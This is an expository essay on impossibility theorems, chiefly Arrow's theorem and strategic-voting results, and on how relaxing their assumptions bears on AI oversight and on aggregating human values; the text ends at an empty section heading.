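# Impossibility theorems about AI oversight and value aggregation, and what happens when their assumptions are relaxed

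## What an impossibility theorem rules out and how its assumptions can be tested

An impossibility theorem, or no-go theorem, is a proof that no object of a stated class meets a stated list of conditions. The most famous examples come from logic and computing. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent, mechanically checkable set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A few years later, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. The main example in economics is Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining people's rankings.

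Such theorems now appear in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some concern whether an overseer (the person, group or program that checks an AI system's work and can correct or stop it) could ever be certain that a system is safe. Others concern how to combine people's values. Developers who want an AI system to serve millions of people who disagree need an aggregation rule, a function that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, choice or objective. Several theorems show that no aggregation rule can have certain combinations of properties that most people would want. Some writers conclude that nobody can oversee advanced AI, or that nobody can combine human values. Whether that follows depends on the assumptions in the proofs and on what happens to each result when one of its assumptions is removed.

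### The logical form

A no-go theorem concerns a class F of candidates and a list of conditions A₁ to Aₙ. It establishes that no member of F meets all the conditions together:

$$\neg\exists x \in F:\; A_1(x)\wedge A_2(x)\wedge\dots\wedge A_n(x)$$

Equivalently, every member of F fails at least one condition, but the theorem doesn't specify which. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of such results in physics, defines a no-go theorem as an argument that certain assumptions together conflict with a theory's predictions, so physicists must abandon at least one of the assumptions.

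For example, suppose Ann and Ben want to divide some identical coins without cutting any. Let F be the set of rules that take the number of coins, n, and return two whole numbers, a for Ann and b for Ben. For every n, the rule must hand out all the coins (a + b = n) and treat the two equally (a = b). No rule in F can do this, because with three coins the two conditions give 2a = 3, and no whole number a satisfies that.

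The proof applies to Ann and Ben only if their procedure belongs to F and they need every condition. If a shop will change one coin for two halves, their procedure returns fractions and so lies outside F. If they don't mind leaving a coin on the table, their procedure can still belong to F, but they have dropped the condition that every coin go to somebody, and one coin each meets the remaining conditions. The post *Impossibility theorems in AI* reproduces a warning from the computer scientist Richard Lipton that somebody who proves that no X solves a problem should then look at methods outside X, and that people who write such proofs are often careless about whether X covers every method.

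This has happened in physics. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five listed conditions, that the symmetries of space and time can combine with the internal symmetries of particles (such as the one that exchanges protons and neutrons) only trivially, with each set acting independently of the other. The result stopped much of the work on the question, as Dardashti recounts in *No-Go Theorems* (2021). Within a few years, three groups that were not trying to refute the theorem had combined the two kinds of symmetry nontrivially. They had dropped an unlisted assumption that the symmetries form a Lie algebra, the standard mathematical structure for the purpose. A more general structure, which mathematicians had introduced in the mid-1950s, allowed the combination. The theorem is still true, but its F was smaller than its readers had supposed.

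A problem can also be stated so strongly that it is trivially impossible to solve. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) surveys results about computers that work together over a network. Lynch's example of this mistake is a problem that requires a system to grant each computer a shared resource but doesn't require the computers to give it back. No system can then succeed, and the result is no help in designing one.

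### Five relaxations

A relaxation drops or weakens one condition of a theorem and keeps the others. Sometimes a designer can then show a concrete procedure, called a witness, that meets all the remaining conditions. This proves that the relaxation is an escape. An impossibility that still holds after the relaxation, perhaps in a weaker form, is called robust. Most attempts at escape use one of five relaxations, all of which can be applied to the coins.

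Ann and Ben can narrow the cases that the rule has to handle. If coins only arrive in even numbers, giving each person n/2 is a witness. This relies on the factual claim that odd numbers will not turn up, which somebody has to check.

Ann and Ben can supply richer information. A rule in F takes only the number of coins as input. Suppose it also takes the money value each of them puts on a coin, say 10 for Ann and 6 for Ben. Ann takes two coins, worth 20 to her, and pays Ben 7. Ben takes one coin, worth 6 to him, plus the 7. Each ends up with 13 by their own valuation. The valuations would rarely be enough without the side payment, so this relaxation changes two things. Dardashti observes that changing one assumption usually affects others. For example, Coleman and Mandula removed a restriction in earlier theorems by moving from pure algebra to a physical theory, but they had to add several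 new assumptions to do it.

If two people divide three coins by tossing fairly for the odd one, each gets 1.5 coins on average, but one still ends up with more than the other. The lottery therefore gets around the impossibility only for people who accept equal prospects in place of equal outcomes. The benefit of randomness can be clearer in computing. Identical computers in a ring, all running the same deterministic program in step, cannot choose a leader because they all do the same thing at every step. If each makes random choices, they can begin to act differently and so choose one. Lynch lists a leader-election method of this kind among several randomised algorithms devised to get around limits on deterministic ones.

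Ann and Ben might instead accept approximate success and allow a difference of one coin. Giving Ann two coins and Ben one is then a witness. A weaker impossibility remains, because with an odd number of coins no rule in F that hands out every coin can get the difference below one. But a gap of one coin matters much less with 3,001 coins than with three. Engineers often relax their requirements in this way. Lynch remarks that most developers who meet a proof that their task is impossible carry on regardless. She attributes this to flexible goals rather than obstinacy, since they may settle for a system that works with sufficiently high probability. She thinks the theorem is still useful because it can lead them to clarify what the system accomplishes.

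Finally, Ann and Ben can change the goal from equal ownership to equal use. If they take turns keeping the odd coin for a week, each has the same use of the money over two weeks. Their holdings are still unequal at every moment, so this doesn't help anyone who wanted equal ownership, but equal use may be all that Ann and Ben wanted.

### The counterfactual test

To apply the counterfactual test, we first work out what would be possible if one assumption did not hold, then check whether the practical problem would go away.

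The witness step drops the assumption and looks for a procedure that meets the remaining conditions. Finding one shows that the impossibility depends on the assumption. If the search fails, a cleverer designer may still succeed, so only a further proof can show that the impossibility holds without the assumption. Intuition is a poor guide here. Lynch reports that her guesses about which way a result would go have been wrong about half the time.

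One of her cases shows how this happens. She and her colleagues studied n computers that share a single variable and must take turns using a resource. If there is a limit on how often one computer may overtake another in the queue, the variable needs at least n + 1 different values. They weakened the condition, so that no computer could wait forever but overtaking was unlimited, and tried to prove that n values were still necessary. This seemed obvious, because with fewer values than computers, the computers could not all uniquely record their presence. They could not complete the proof, and by examining why, they found an algorithm that needed only around n/2 values. Lynch calls it a "counterexample algorithm" because it had no practical use, but it is still a witness, since it proves that fewer than n values can be enough.

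The relevance step is to suppose that the theorem is false and check whether the practical difficulty would vanish. This matters because a theorem can be true, and apply to a design in every detail, without being the reason the problem is hard. If three coins could be split evenly between Ann and Ben, a quarrel over the odd coin would end. But if they were quarreling because Ann thinks she earned all three, the quarrel would continue, because she objects to an equal split.

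### Prohibition or guide

In *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023) distinguish two ways of reading impossibility theorems. On the "what-not" view, the assumptions are close to sacred, so a theorem forces a painful choice between giving up the goal and giving up an assumption. They think this is roughly right for Bell's theorem in quantum physics. On the "how-to" view, which they defend for Arrow's theorem and for Haag's theorem in quantum field theory, a theorem is chiefly useful as a guide to alternatives. They compare each assumption to the setting of one dial on a combination lock. The theorem establishes only that the current combination does not open the lock.

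Their worked example is a dispute over land use in part of the Shoshone National Forest. In the mid-1990s the United States Forest Service had to plan for a proposed oil and gas lease there, and new legal frameworks and public scrutiny meant that it had to involve the oil company, local industries and units of government. These parties disagreed about which of several plans was best. According to Freeborn and colleagues, participatory planning led to more sustainable plans, even though Arrow's theorem would seem to imply that it would fail. The theorem shows that no aggregation rule can have all of a short list of democratic properties when there are three or more options.

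Freeborn and colleagues give two explanations, which match the two steps of the counterfactual test. The first is a witness. The legally required environmental impact statement puts the plans in a natural order, and they infer that with an odd number of voters some plan will beat every other in pairwise votes. This inference also requires that each party like plans less the further they lie from its favourite, a premise they leave out. The second explanation concerns relevance. The Service needed a plan that the parties would not challenge, so the parties had to see the procedure as fair and transparent. It did not need a complete democratic ranking of the options. Even with a perfect aggregation rule, it would still have had to win their trust.

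The number of possible combinations of assumptions doesn't show that any of them works, so it should not be enough to calm worries about Arrow's theorem, although Freeborn and colleagues suggest it might be. Dardashti points out that an assumption weak enough to escape one no-go theorem may still be ruled out by another. Optimism should wait until someone finds a combination that works. The same caution applies to *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis that takes the how-to view furthest for AI. It recasts sixteen limits as design specifications, each with a boundary that an engineer can compute, a penalty for crossing it and a rule for building around it. Those rules are only as useful as the fit between each theorem's model and the actual system.

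What a theorem rules out also depends on the question it is used to answer. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that a mathematical result becomes a no-go theorem only relative to a question, and that each question brings unstated "plausibility constraints" on what counts as an acceptable answer. His main example is a result by Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger. Three particles go to three distant laboratories, and each laboratory makes one of two measurements, x or y, and gets +1 or −1. For a certain preparation of the particles, quantum mechanics predicts that the three results multiply to +1 whenever one laboratory measures x and the other two measure y. There are three such predictions, one for each laboratory that could measure x. If each particle carried fixed answers from the start, every y answer would occur twice in the product of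 these predictions and cancel, so the three x answers would have to multiply to +1. But quantum mechanics predicts −1 when all three laboratories measure x, and experiments agree.

As a claim about nature, that is a striking refutation of fixed answers. But suppose Ray claims that a sealed box is a quantum computer because its calculation depends on particles prepared in this way. A sceptic need only describe an ordinary machine that Ray could have built instead. In one such machine, one part sends another a single bit to report which measurement it made, and the receiving part flips its answer when necessary. Such signalling would look like a conspiracy in a theory of nature, but it is ordinary engineering in a machine, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Ray could still make his case with a wider range of measurements, because Cuffaro notes that the extra signalling they require probably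 grows without limit.

### The survey of results about AI

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sorted the theorems they consider relevant to AI into five categories by mechanism. Deduction covers limits on what anyone can prove or compute with certainty, such as Turing's result. Indistinguishability covers cases in which different causes leave identical evidence. For instance, a person's behaviour fits many combinations of what she wants and how she plans, and more observation of the same kind will not separate them. Induction covers cases in which more evidence would help, but a learner has only a finite amount. Trade-off theorems, such as Arrow's, show that several desirable properties cannot all hold at once. Intractability covers problems that would take more time, memory or computing power to solve than anyone has.

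The category of a result hints at which assumption to relax. If the result rests on indistinguishability, more of the same data won't help, and progress requires a new kind of input or an extra assumption. If it describes a trade-off, weakening one of the competing properties can remove the conflict. If it shows that a problem is intractable, the problem may become tractable when approximate solutions are accepted or the range of cases is narrowed.

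Brcic and Yampolskiy also warn in their survey that some of the theorems are "too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit application", a warning made more credible by the fact that several of the results are Yampolskiy's own. One of his results is that humanity cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. The proof relies on a self-referential paradox and covers only explicit control, in which the system takes every order literally. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that the same proof would apply to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even to a person's control over herself. Employers direct staff and people keep resolutions, imperfectly but often well enough, so the proof must rule out a stricter kind of control than most overseers need. The survey leaves open whether looser kinds are possible, in which the system applies common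 sense to an order or infers the intention behind it.

The theorem on unpredictability also rules out less than its popular reading suggests. It excludes precise and consistent prediction of what a smarter system will do, but not imperfect predictions that are still useful. Brcic and Yampolskiy regard the results from deduction as the most damning for AI safety. They conclude that 100 per cent guarantees are out of reach but probabilistic ones are attainable. They don't prove that probabilistic guarantees are attainable for advanced systems, and they leave open how high the probability would have to be.

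## Arrow's theorem with each condition removed in turn

Before Arrow, writers on voting such as the Marquis de Condorcet in eighteenth-century France had mostly studied the faults of particular methods. In work published in 1951, Arrow instead started from a list of properties and asked which methods have all of them.

### The five conditions

Take a finite group of at least two people and a fixed list of at least three options. Each person ranks the options from best to worst, possibly with ties. A profile is the full list of everybody's rankings. In this setting, an aggregation rule turns a profile into a collective comparison of every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their standard form:

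- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every profile, whatever people happen to prefer.
- Social ordering: the collective comparisons always form a ranking, possibly with ties. They must be transitive, so if X is at least level with Y, and Y with Z, then X is at least level with Z.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
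- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective comparison of X with Y depends only on how each person compares X with Y, and not on where anybody puts Z.

No rule meets all five conditions. *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023) recounts that Blau found minor mistakes in Arrow's first, slightly different version, and Arrow then adjusted the conditions.

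Arrow's theorem holds for at least two voters and at least three options. Freeborn and colleagues reverse these numbers, stating it for "at least three voters and two alternatives". With only two options, majority voting meets every condition for any group of two or more voters, provided that equal votes count as a tie.

### Majority cycles and the proof

Majority voting on each pair of options meets every condition except social ordering. Suppose Ann ranks the options X, Y, Z, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X, and Cara ranks them Z, X, Y. Ann and Cara prefer X to Y, Ann and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Cara prefer Z to X. The collective preference therefore runs in a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle. Whichever option the group picks, two of its three members prefer the same other option.

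A cycle also gives power to whoever arranges the votes. If the group first chooses between X and Y and then puts the winner against Z, it ends up with Z. If it starts with Y and Z, it ends up with X. Arrow later defended the ordering condition by arguing that a collective choice shouldn't depend on the path taken to it.

The proof shows that every other rule also fails on the same three rankings. A group of voters is decisive if the collective ranking follows them whenever they all strictly prefer one option to another. The proof has two steps, which Chatterjee and Sen (2014) call field expansion and group contraction in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*.

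For field expansion, suppose that in one profile every member of a group G prefers X to Y, everyone else prefers Y to X, and the collective ranking puts X above Y. Now consider a profile in which the members of G rank X above Y and Y above Z, while everyone else puts Y first. The collective ranking still puts X above Y, by independence, and it puts Y above Z because everyone does. By transitivity, it puts X above Z. The others may rank X and Z either way, and by independence the collective ranking of X and Z depends only on how individuals rank those two. So G's preference for X over Z prevails whatever the others prefer. Similar arguments extend this result to every pair, which makes G decisive.

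For group contraction, start with the whole electorate, which is decisive by the Pareto condition. Split any decisive group into two smaller groups, G₁ and G₂. Give everybody in G₁ Ann's ranking (X, Y, Z), everybody in G₂ Ben's (Y, Z, X), and all the other voters Cara's (Z, X, Y). Both parts of the decisive group prefer Y to Z, so Y comes above Z. There are two possibilities for X:

- If X comes above Z, then G₁ has prevailed against everybody else, since only its members prefer X to Z. By field expansion, G₁ is decisive.
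- If X does not come above Z, then Y, which is above Z, must also be above X. Only G₂ prefers Y to X, so G₂ is decisive.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. Since the number of voters is finite, repeated splitting eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

This argument uses every condition, so removing any one of them might allow a rule that meets the other four. If non-dictatorship is removed, an obvious but useless example is a rule that always copies Ann's ranking.

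### Restricting what people can prefer

The contraction step needs voters who hold all three rankings in the cycle, but in some settings at least one of those rankings cannot occur. Suppose a town is choosing a budget for its library, and each resident has a favourite figure and likes budgets less and less as they move away from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line, majority voting always produces a ranking. The top choice is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites. It beats any lower budget because the median voter and everybody with a higher favourite prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same argument works against any higher budget.

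When voters' preferences are single-peaked, majority voting satisfies Arrow's other conditions, because such voters cannot form the cycle. In the cycle, every option is some voter's last choice. But however X, Y and Z lie along a line, no voter with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last.

With an even number of voters, majority voting may not produce a ranking even when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose one voter ranks the options Z, X, Y and the other ranks them Y, Z, X. Their preferences are single-peaked along the line Y, Z, X. Majority voting ties X with Y and Y with Z, so a ranking would also have to tie X with Z, but both voters prefer Z to X. Hervé Moulin solved this by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which makes the total odd. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that the Forest Service, in their example, could count its own preference twice.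 This also breaks ties, but it gives the Forest Service extra weight.

Not every restriction on preferences is enough. Arrow pointed out that if people care only about their own consumption, a rule has to handle only selfish preferences. But selfish people can still produce a cycle. Here are three ways to divide a cake of six slices:

| Division | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
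| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If each of them only wants more cake, their rankings are the ones that produced the cycle above. Single-peaked preferences are most plausible when everyone judges the options by the same feature, such as cost or temperature. A division of cake has no such feature, because each person cares about a different share. Discussion may help people see a choice along one dimension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from List and colleagues that deliberation can bring preferences closer to being single-peaked, though not always.

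### Letting other options count

Without independence, many rules satisfy Arrow's other conditions. The best-known example is the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place on each voter's list. With four options, a first place earns four points and a last place earns one. Suppose one voter ranks the options X, Y, Z, W and two others rank them Y, X, Z, W. Y then wins by 11 points to X's 10. If the first voter moves Y from second place to last, Y falls to 9 points and X wins. This violates independence, because the collective ranking of X and Y has reversed although no voter has changed their mind about which of the two is better. It also gives the first voter a reason to lie about Y, a problem covered by the theorems on strategic voting.

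How much is lost by dropping independence depends on why people wanted it. Arrow argued for it partly because nobody can observe people's preferences about unavailable options. Gerry Mackie replies that independence also excludes preferences about available ones. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would have required ranking Bush and Gore without considering what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

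Independence can also exclude information about fairness. In an example from Marc Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. One test of whether this division is fair is whether either would prefer the other's basket. Applying this test requires knowing how each would rank a swap, even when the choice is between the present division and some third one. Fleurbaey therefore defends a weaker condition, which lets the comparison of two options also depend on which other options each person finds exactly as good as either of them. Some rules satisfy this condition along with Arrow's other conditions.

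I think this makes independence the easiest of the five conditions to give up, at least where the list of options is fixed in advance. If someone can add or remove options, a rule like the Borda count lets that person influence the result.

### Dropping unanimity or transitivity

Removing the Pareto condition gains very little, even though the proof uses it at every stage. Robert Wilson replaced it with the much weaker requirement that, for any two options, the rule ranks the first at least as high as the second under some profile. He proved that the rule must then follow one person's ranking, reverse one person's ranking, or declare all the options tied whatever anybody prefers.

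Dropping Wilson's requirement as well allows a few more rules. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel 2009) describes all of them for the case where neither the voters nor the collective may rank two options as equal. Each such rule sorts the options into blocks and fixes the order of the blocks. Within a block of three or more, it copies or reverses one voter's ranking. Within a block of two, it may use any method that can produce either order. For example, a rule could always put X and Y above Z and W, and let an odd number of voters decide the order within each pair by majority. This never creates a cycle, but Z can never come above X, even if every voter wants it to. The impossibility therefore largely survives without the Pareto condition, because every remaining rule ignores all voters, or all but one, when ranking some pairs of options.

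Amartya Sen showed that a rule can meet Arrow's other conditions if transitivity is required only of strict collective preferences, not of ties. One such rule puts X above Y only if every voter strictly prefers X, and ties them if neither option has unanimous support. Suppose one voter ranks Z first, X second and Y third, while another ranks Y first, Z second and X third. The rule ties X with Y and Y with Z, but puts Z above X. It has no dictator, but it gives every voter a veto, so any disagreement over two options leaves them tied.

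Allan Gibbard proved that every rule of this kind creates an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way when they all agree and can each block any strict preference they oppose. The oligarchy may be the whole electorate or just a few people, and if it has only one member, that person is a dictator.

A still weaker requirement is that strict preferences never form a cycle. This guarantees that a finite list always has at least one option that nothing beats, which may be all a committee needs. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein found that vetoes arise here too. They considered rules under which, if two options are tied and one voter moves towards X, X comes out ahead. With at least four voters and three options, any such rule that meets the unrestricted-domain, Pareto and independence conditions gives somebody a veto. Weakening transitivity therefore removes the need for a dictator,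 but under these conditions at least one voter can still block decisions.

### Infinitely many voters

Group contraction ends with one person only because the number of voters is finite. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that with infinitely many voters, some rule meets all five conditions. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann replied two years later that such a rule is less democratic than it looks, because the contraction step still works. If we split the electorate in half, one half is decisive, and if we split that half again, one of the quarters is decisive. After ten splits, the decisive group is less than a thousandth of the electorate, and the splitting can continue forever. Kirman and Sondermann called the limit of these shrinking groups an "invisible dictator".

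Fishburn's proof shows that a suitable rule exists but doesn't provide one that anybody could write down and use. No real electorate is infinite, so the result matters mainly as a model of very large ones. In that model, a tiny group can still overrule everybody else, which is much of what the non-dictatorship condition was meant to prevent.

### Strength of preference and comparisons between people

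Arrow's rules use only people's rankings of the options, which don't show how strong their preferences are. We could instead have each person give every option a number, its utility, and rank the options by total utility, but the numbers help only if we can compare them between people.

Suppose Ann gives X a utility of 10 and Y a utility of 0, while Ben gives X 4 and Y 6. The totals are 14 for X and 6 for Y, so X wins. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten changes the totals to 50 for X and 60 for Y, so Y wins. Yet Ben's new numbers describe the same preferences on a different scale, just as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If nothing links Ben's scale to Ann's, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

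Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility returns in this case. The reason is short. If the scales are separate, a rule must give the same answer when we replace each person's utility function Uᵢ with

$$a_i + b_iU_i, \qquad b_i>0$$

where we can choose aᵢ and bᵢ separately for each person. Independence means that only two numbers per person, those for X and Y, can affect the comparison of X with Y. By choosing aᵢ and bᵢ, we can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. The rule therefore cannot use anything about them except their order, which is all that Arrow allowed in the first place.

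Once people's utility scales are comparable, several rules satisfy Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities. One rule adds up utilities. It requires comparable differences, so that we know whether Ann's gain from X is bigger than Ben's loss. Another, inspired by John Rawls, ranks options by how well off the worst-off person would be. It requires comparable levels, so that we know who is worst off.

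Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Answering him requires a way to compare the two people's scales, and their choices alone don't provide one. Ben would make the same choices whether we write his utilities as 4 and 6 or as 40 and 60. We might compare people empirically, for example by claiming that two people who are equally short of food suffer to a similar degree. This requires evidence about their circumstances and reactions, and the assumption that similar outward signs go with similar experiences. Money can't serve as the common scale, because the same sum may matter much more to a poor person than to a rich one.

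The link might instead be a moral stipulation. For example, a designer could score everybody's favourite option 1 and their least favourite 0, on the grounds that each person should have an equal say. This treats somebody with a slight preference between the best and worst options like somebody whose life depends on the result, so it needs a moral defence. It also violates independence. If Ann comes to like her least favourite option even less, her scores for the others move closer together, and this may reverse the collective ranking of two of them even though her feelings about those two haven't changed.

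Voting by grades avoids numbers but still requires some comparability between voters. Suppose an odd number of voters grade each option on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent", and the rule ranks the options by their median grades. This rule meets Arrow's conditions restated for grades, and Arrow accepted in a 2012 interview that voting by grades lay outside his theorem. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a more refined version, insist that voters must share a common language of grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if voters may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies. Still, a shared idea of what "good" means is probably easier to achieve than a shared unit of welfare.

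### Accepting an occasional cycle

Perhaps a group could keep majority voting and accept a rare cycle. If three voters each pick one of the six strict rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a cycle, or about 5.6 per cent. As the number of voters grows, the chance rises towards 8.8 per cent, a result that Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, traces to Guilbaud in 1952.

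To derive it, go round the circle of comparisons (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X) and write +1 each time the majority agrees and −1 each time it disagrees. With an odd number of voters, call the three results M₁, M₂ and M₃. There is a cycle exactly when they are all equal. By symmetry, each pair of results has the same average product, so

$$P(\text{cycle})=\tfrac14\bigl(1+3\,E[M_1M_2]\bigr)$$

For a single voter, two neighbouring comparisons have the same sign in two of the six rankings and opposite signs in the other four, so their average product is −1/3. With many voters, the margins of victory approach a normal distribution with that correlation, and the formula gives

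$$1-\frac{3\arccos(-1/3)}{2\pi}\approx 0.088$$

Real voters don't choose their rankings at random, so this probability is a benchmark rather than a forecast. It is zero if voters' preferences are single-peaked.

Another rule might produce cycles less often than majority voting, since Arrow's theorem guarantees only that at least one profile produces a cycle. With three options and a hundred voters, a single such profile would have about a 1 in 10⁷⁸ chance of occurring if all strict profiles were equally likely, which is too small to matter in practice. *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem* (Kalai, 2002) shows that, with three options, a balanced rule that satisfies independence can make cycles this rare only if it is close to a dictatorship. A rule is balanced if it is equally likely to rank any pair either way when voters choose their rankings at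 random. If the chance of a cycle under such a rule is below ε, the rule differs from a dictatorship on at most a fraction Kε of profiles, where K is a constant. A rule that reverses one voter's ranking also counts as a dictatorship here.

Mossel removed the balance requirement and allowed any number of options. With three options, his theorem covers every rule that satisfies independence, differs from each dictatorship on at least a fraction ε of profiles, and ranks each option above each other option with probability at least ε. The last requirement is necessary because a rule can avoid most cycles by nearly always ranking the same option first. Every rule the theorem covers produces a cycle with probability at least δ, where δ is positive and depends on ε but not on the number of voters.

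The central step in his proof looks for two different voters with real influence, one over the comparison of X with Y and the other over the comparison of Y with Z. With some probability, both of their votes are decisive at once, and then some combination of their two rankings creates a cycle. If no voter has much influence, the proof instead compares the rule with majority voting.

The guaranteed δ is extremely small. Mossel's formula is exp(−C/ε²¹) for a constant C, so for ε = 0.1 the exponent is −C times 10²¹. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, improved this to a constant times ε³ for three options and showed that no much better formula is possible, but he notes that his constant is also extremely small. These theorems therefore prove that a larger electorate will not eliminate the problem, but they don't give an engineer a useful failure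 rate. Mossel also reports a more informative result, which is that majority voting has the lowest chance of a cycle among balanced rules in which no voter has much influence. For large electorates with random preferences, the chance of a cycle under such rules is therefore at least about 8.8 per cent.

A committee can still plan for the occasional cycle. It could use majority voting and switch to the Borda count only when a cycle appears, which would always produce a ranking but violate independence. It could also draw lots, and maximal lotteries apply a more developed version of this idea to AI training. But if preferences are close to random, the committee cannot make cycles negligible while keeping independence and spreading influence widely.

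### Running the test by computer

Removing conditions by hand is slow, so some researchers use computers. Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, reduced Arrow's theorem to a case small enough for a computer to check. They proved that an acceptable rule for any larger case could be reduced to one for two voters and three options by repeating two steps. We could always remove some option, by putting it last on everybody's list and ignoring it, and still have an acceptable rule for the others. We could also always find two voters and make one copy the other without creating a dictator. So if no acceptable rule exists for two voters and three options, none exists for any larger case.

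Even this small case has too many rules to check one by one. Two voters with six possible strict rankings each can produce 36 profiles, and a rule may assign any of six collective rankings to each profile, so there are 6³⁶ rules, or about 10²⁸. Tang and Lin's program built up rules one profile at a time and backtracked as soon as a partial rule broke a condition. In less than a second, it found that exactly two rules satisfy both unanimity and independence, one that always adopts the first voter's ranking and one that always adopts the second's.

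Tang and Lin then removed unanimity and ran the search again. Only 94 rules satisfied independence, and Mossel's description of such rules accounts for all of them. Four follow or reverse one voter's ranking, and six return the same ranking whatever the voters prefer. The other 84 fix one option permanently at the top or bottom and use the votes only to order the remaining two. By studying the list, Tang and Lin arrived at a new theorem that implies both Arrow's and Wilson's. Chatterjee and Sen think nobody could have conjectured it without a computer. Much of the impossibility comes from independence, which eliminates almost every rule by itself.

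*Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2014) extended the method from one theorem to a collection of possible conditions, or axioms. Unlike Arrow's, these axioms concern a person who can rank individual outcomes and wants to rank sets of outcomes, without knowing which member of a set she will get. One axiom requires that adding an outcome better than everything in a set improves the set, and that adding one worse than everything in it makes it worse. Another requires that if one set is better than another, adding the same new outcome to both does not reverse the order. Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 that these two reasonable-seeming axioms conflict when there are six or more outcomes.

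Geist and Endriss took 20 axioms from the literature and tested every combination, about a million, with each number of outcomes up to eight. They first proved that if axioms of a certain logical form conflict with a small number of outcomes, they also conflict with any larger number. At one second per test, the search would have taken about 100 days, but they finished in roughly one day by skipping tests whose results they could infer. They could do this because adding axioms to a conflicting set never removes the conflict, and every subset of a consistent set is consistent.

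The search found 312,432 inconsistent combinations of axioms, which reduce to 84 minimal impossibility theorems. In each theorem, dropping any one axiom removes the conflict for the number of outcomes searched, but the conflict may return with more outcomes. One of the 84 involves four axioms that other researchers had published as consistent in 2000. A 2003 correction pointed out the mistake but not that the axioms cannot all be satisfied together.

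The method suits problems that reduce to a finite number of cases. Chatterjee and Sen expect it to be less useful for rules that involve lotteries, numerical utilities or goods that people can divide in any proportion, because these allow infinitely many possibilities even with two voters and three options.

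## Theorems about strategic voting and dishonest feedback

Arrow's theorem assumes that everyone's true ranking is known. In practice, an aggregation rule receives only ballots, and a voter who understands the rule can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her preferences. Conitzer and Walsh give an example in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Ann, Ben and Cara choose among X, Y and Z by plurality, so the option with the most first-place votes wins, and ties are broken alphabetically. Ann votes for X and Ben for Y. Cara ranks the options Z, Y, X. If she votes for Z, each option gets one vote and X, her last choice, wins the tie-break. She does better by voting for Y, her second choice, which then wins by two votes to one.

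The Borda count has the same weakness, as the earlier four-option example showed. In lecture slides, Shah quotes Borda's reply to his critics: "My scheme is intended only for honest men!"

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved, in 1973 and 1975, a theorem about rules that take a ranking from each voter and return one winner without using chance. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three options can win, then one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins. With only two possible winners, majority voting is strategyproof, because a voter can never gain by voting for the option she likes less.

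Conitzer and Walsh dispute the view that strategic voting is harmless. They argue that a widely liked option can lose simply because everybody expects it to, and nobody will learn from the ballots how popular it was. Well-informed voters also gain an advantage over the rest. For anyone who collects preferences to train an AI system, the loss of information is probably the most serious of these problems.

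### Deriving the theorem from Arrow's

Suppose X wins under a strategyproof rule, where we ignore any option that can never win. If one voter then changes her ballot without moving anything from below X to above it, X must still win. Suppose Y won instead. If the voter originally ranked Y above X, she gained by switching to the new ballot. Otherwise, Y is below X on both ballots, and a voter who sincerely held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.

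A similar argument shows that if everybody puts the same few options on top, one of those options wins. We can therefore use the rule to build a collective ranking. To compare X with Y, we move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and see which wins. The result depends only on how voters rank X against Y, so independence holds. If everybody prefers X to Y, X wins, so the Pareto condition holds. The ranking has no cycles, because if X wins when we move X, Y and Z to the top, it still wins when we move Y or Z back down. By Arrow's theorem, this ranking has a dictator. The original rule always elects the option at the top of the ranking, so the same person dictates the winner.

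This proof derives Arrow's independence condition from strategyproofness instead of assuming it. Giving up independence, which looked like the easiest of Arrow's conditions to drop, therefore doesn't help anyone who wants honest ballots.

### Approval and score voting

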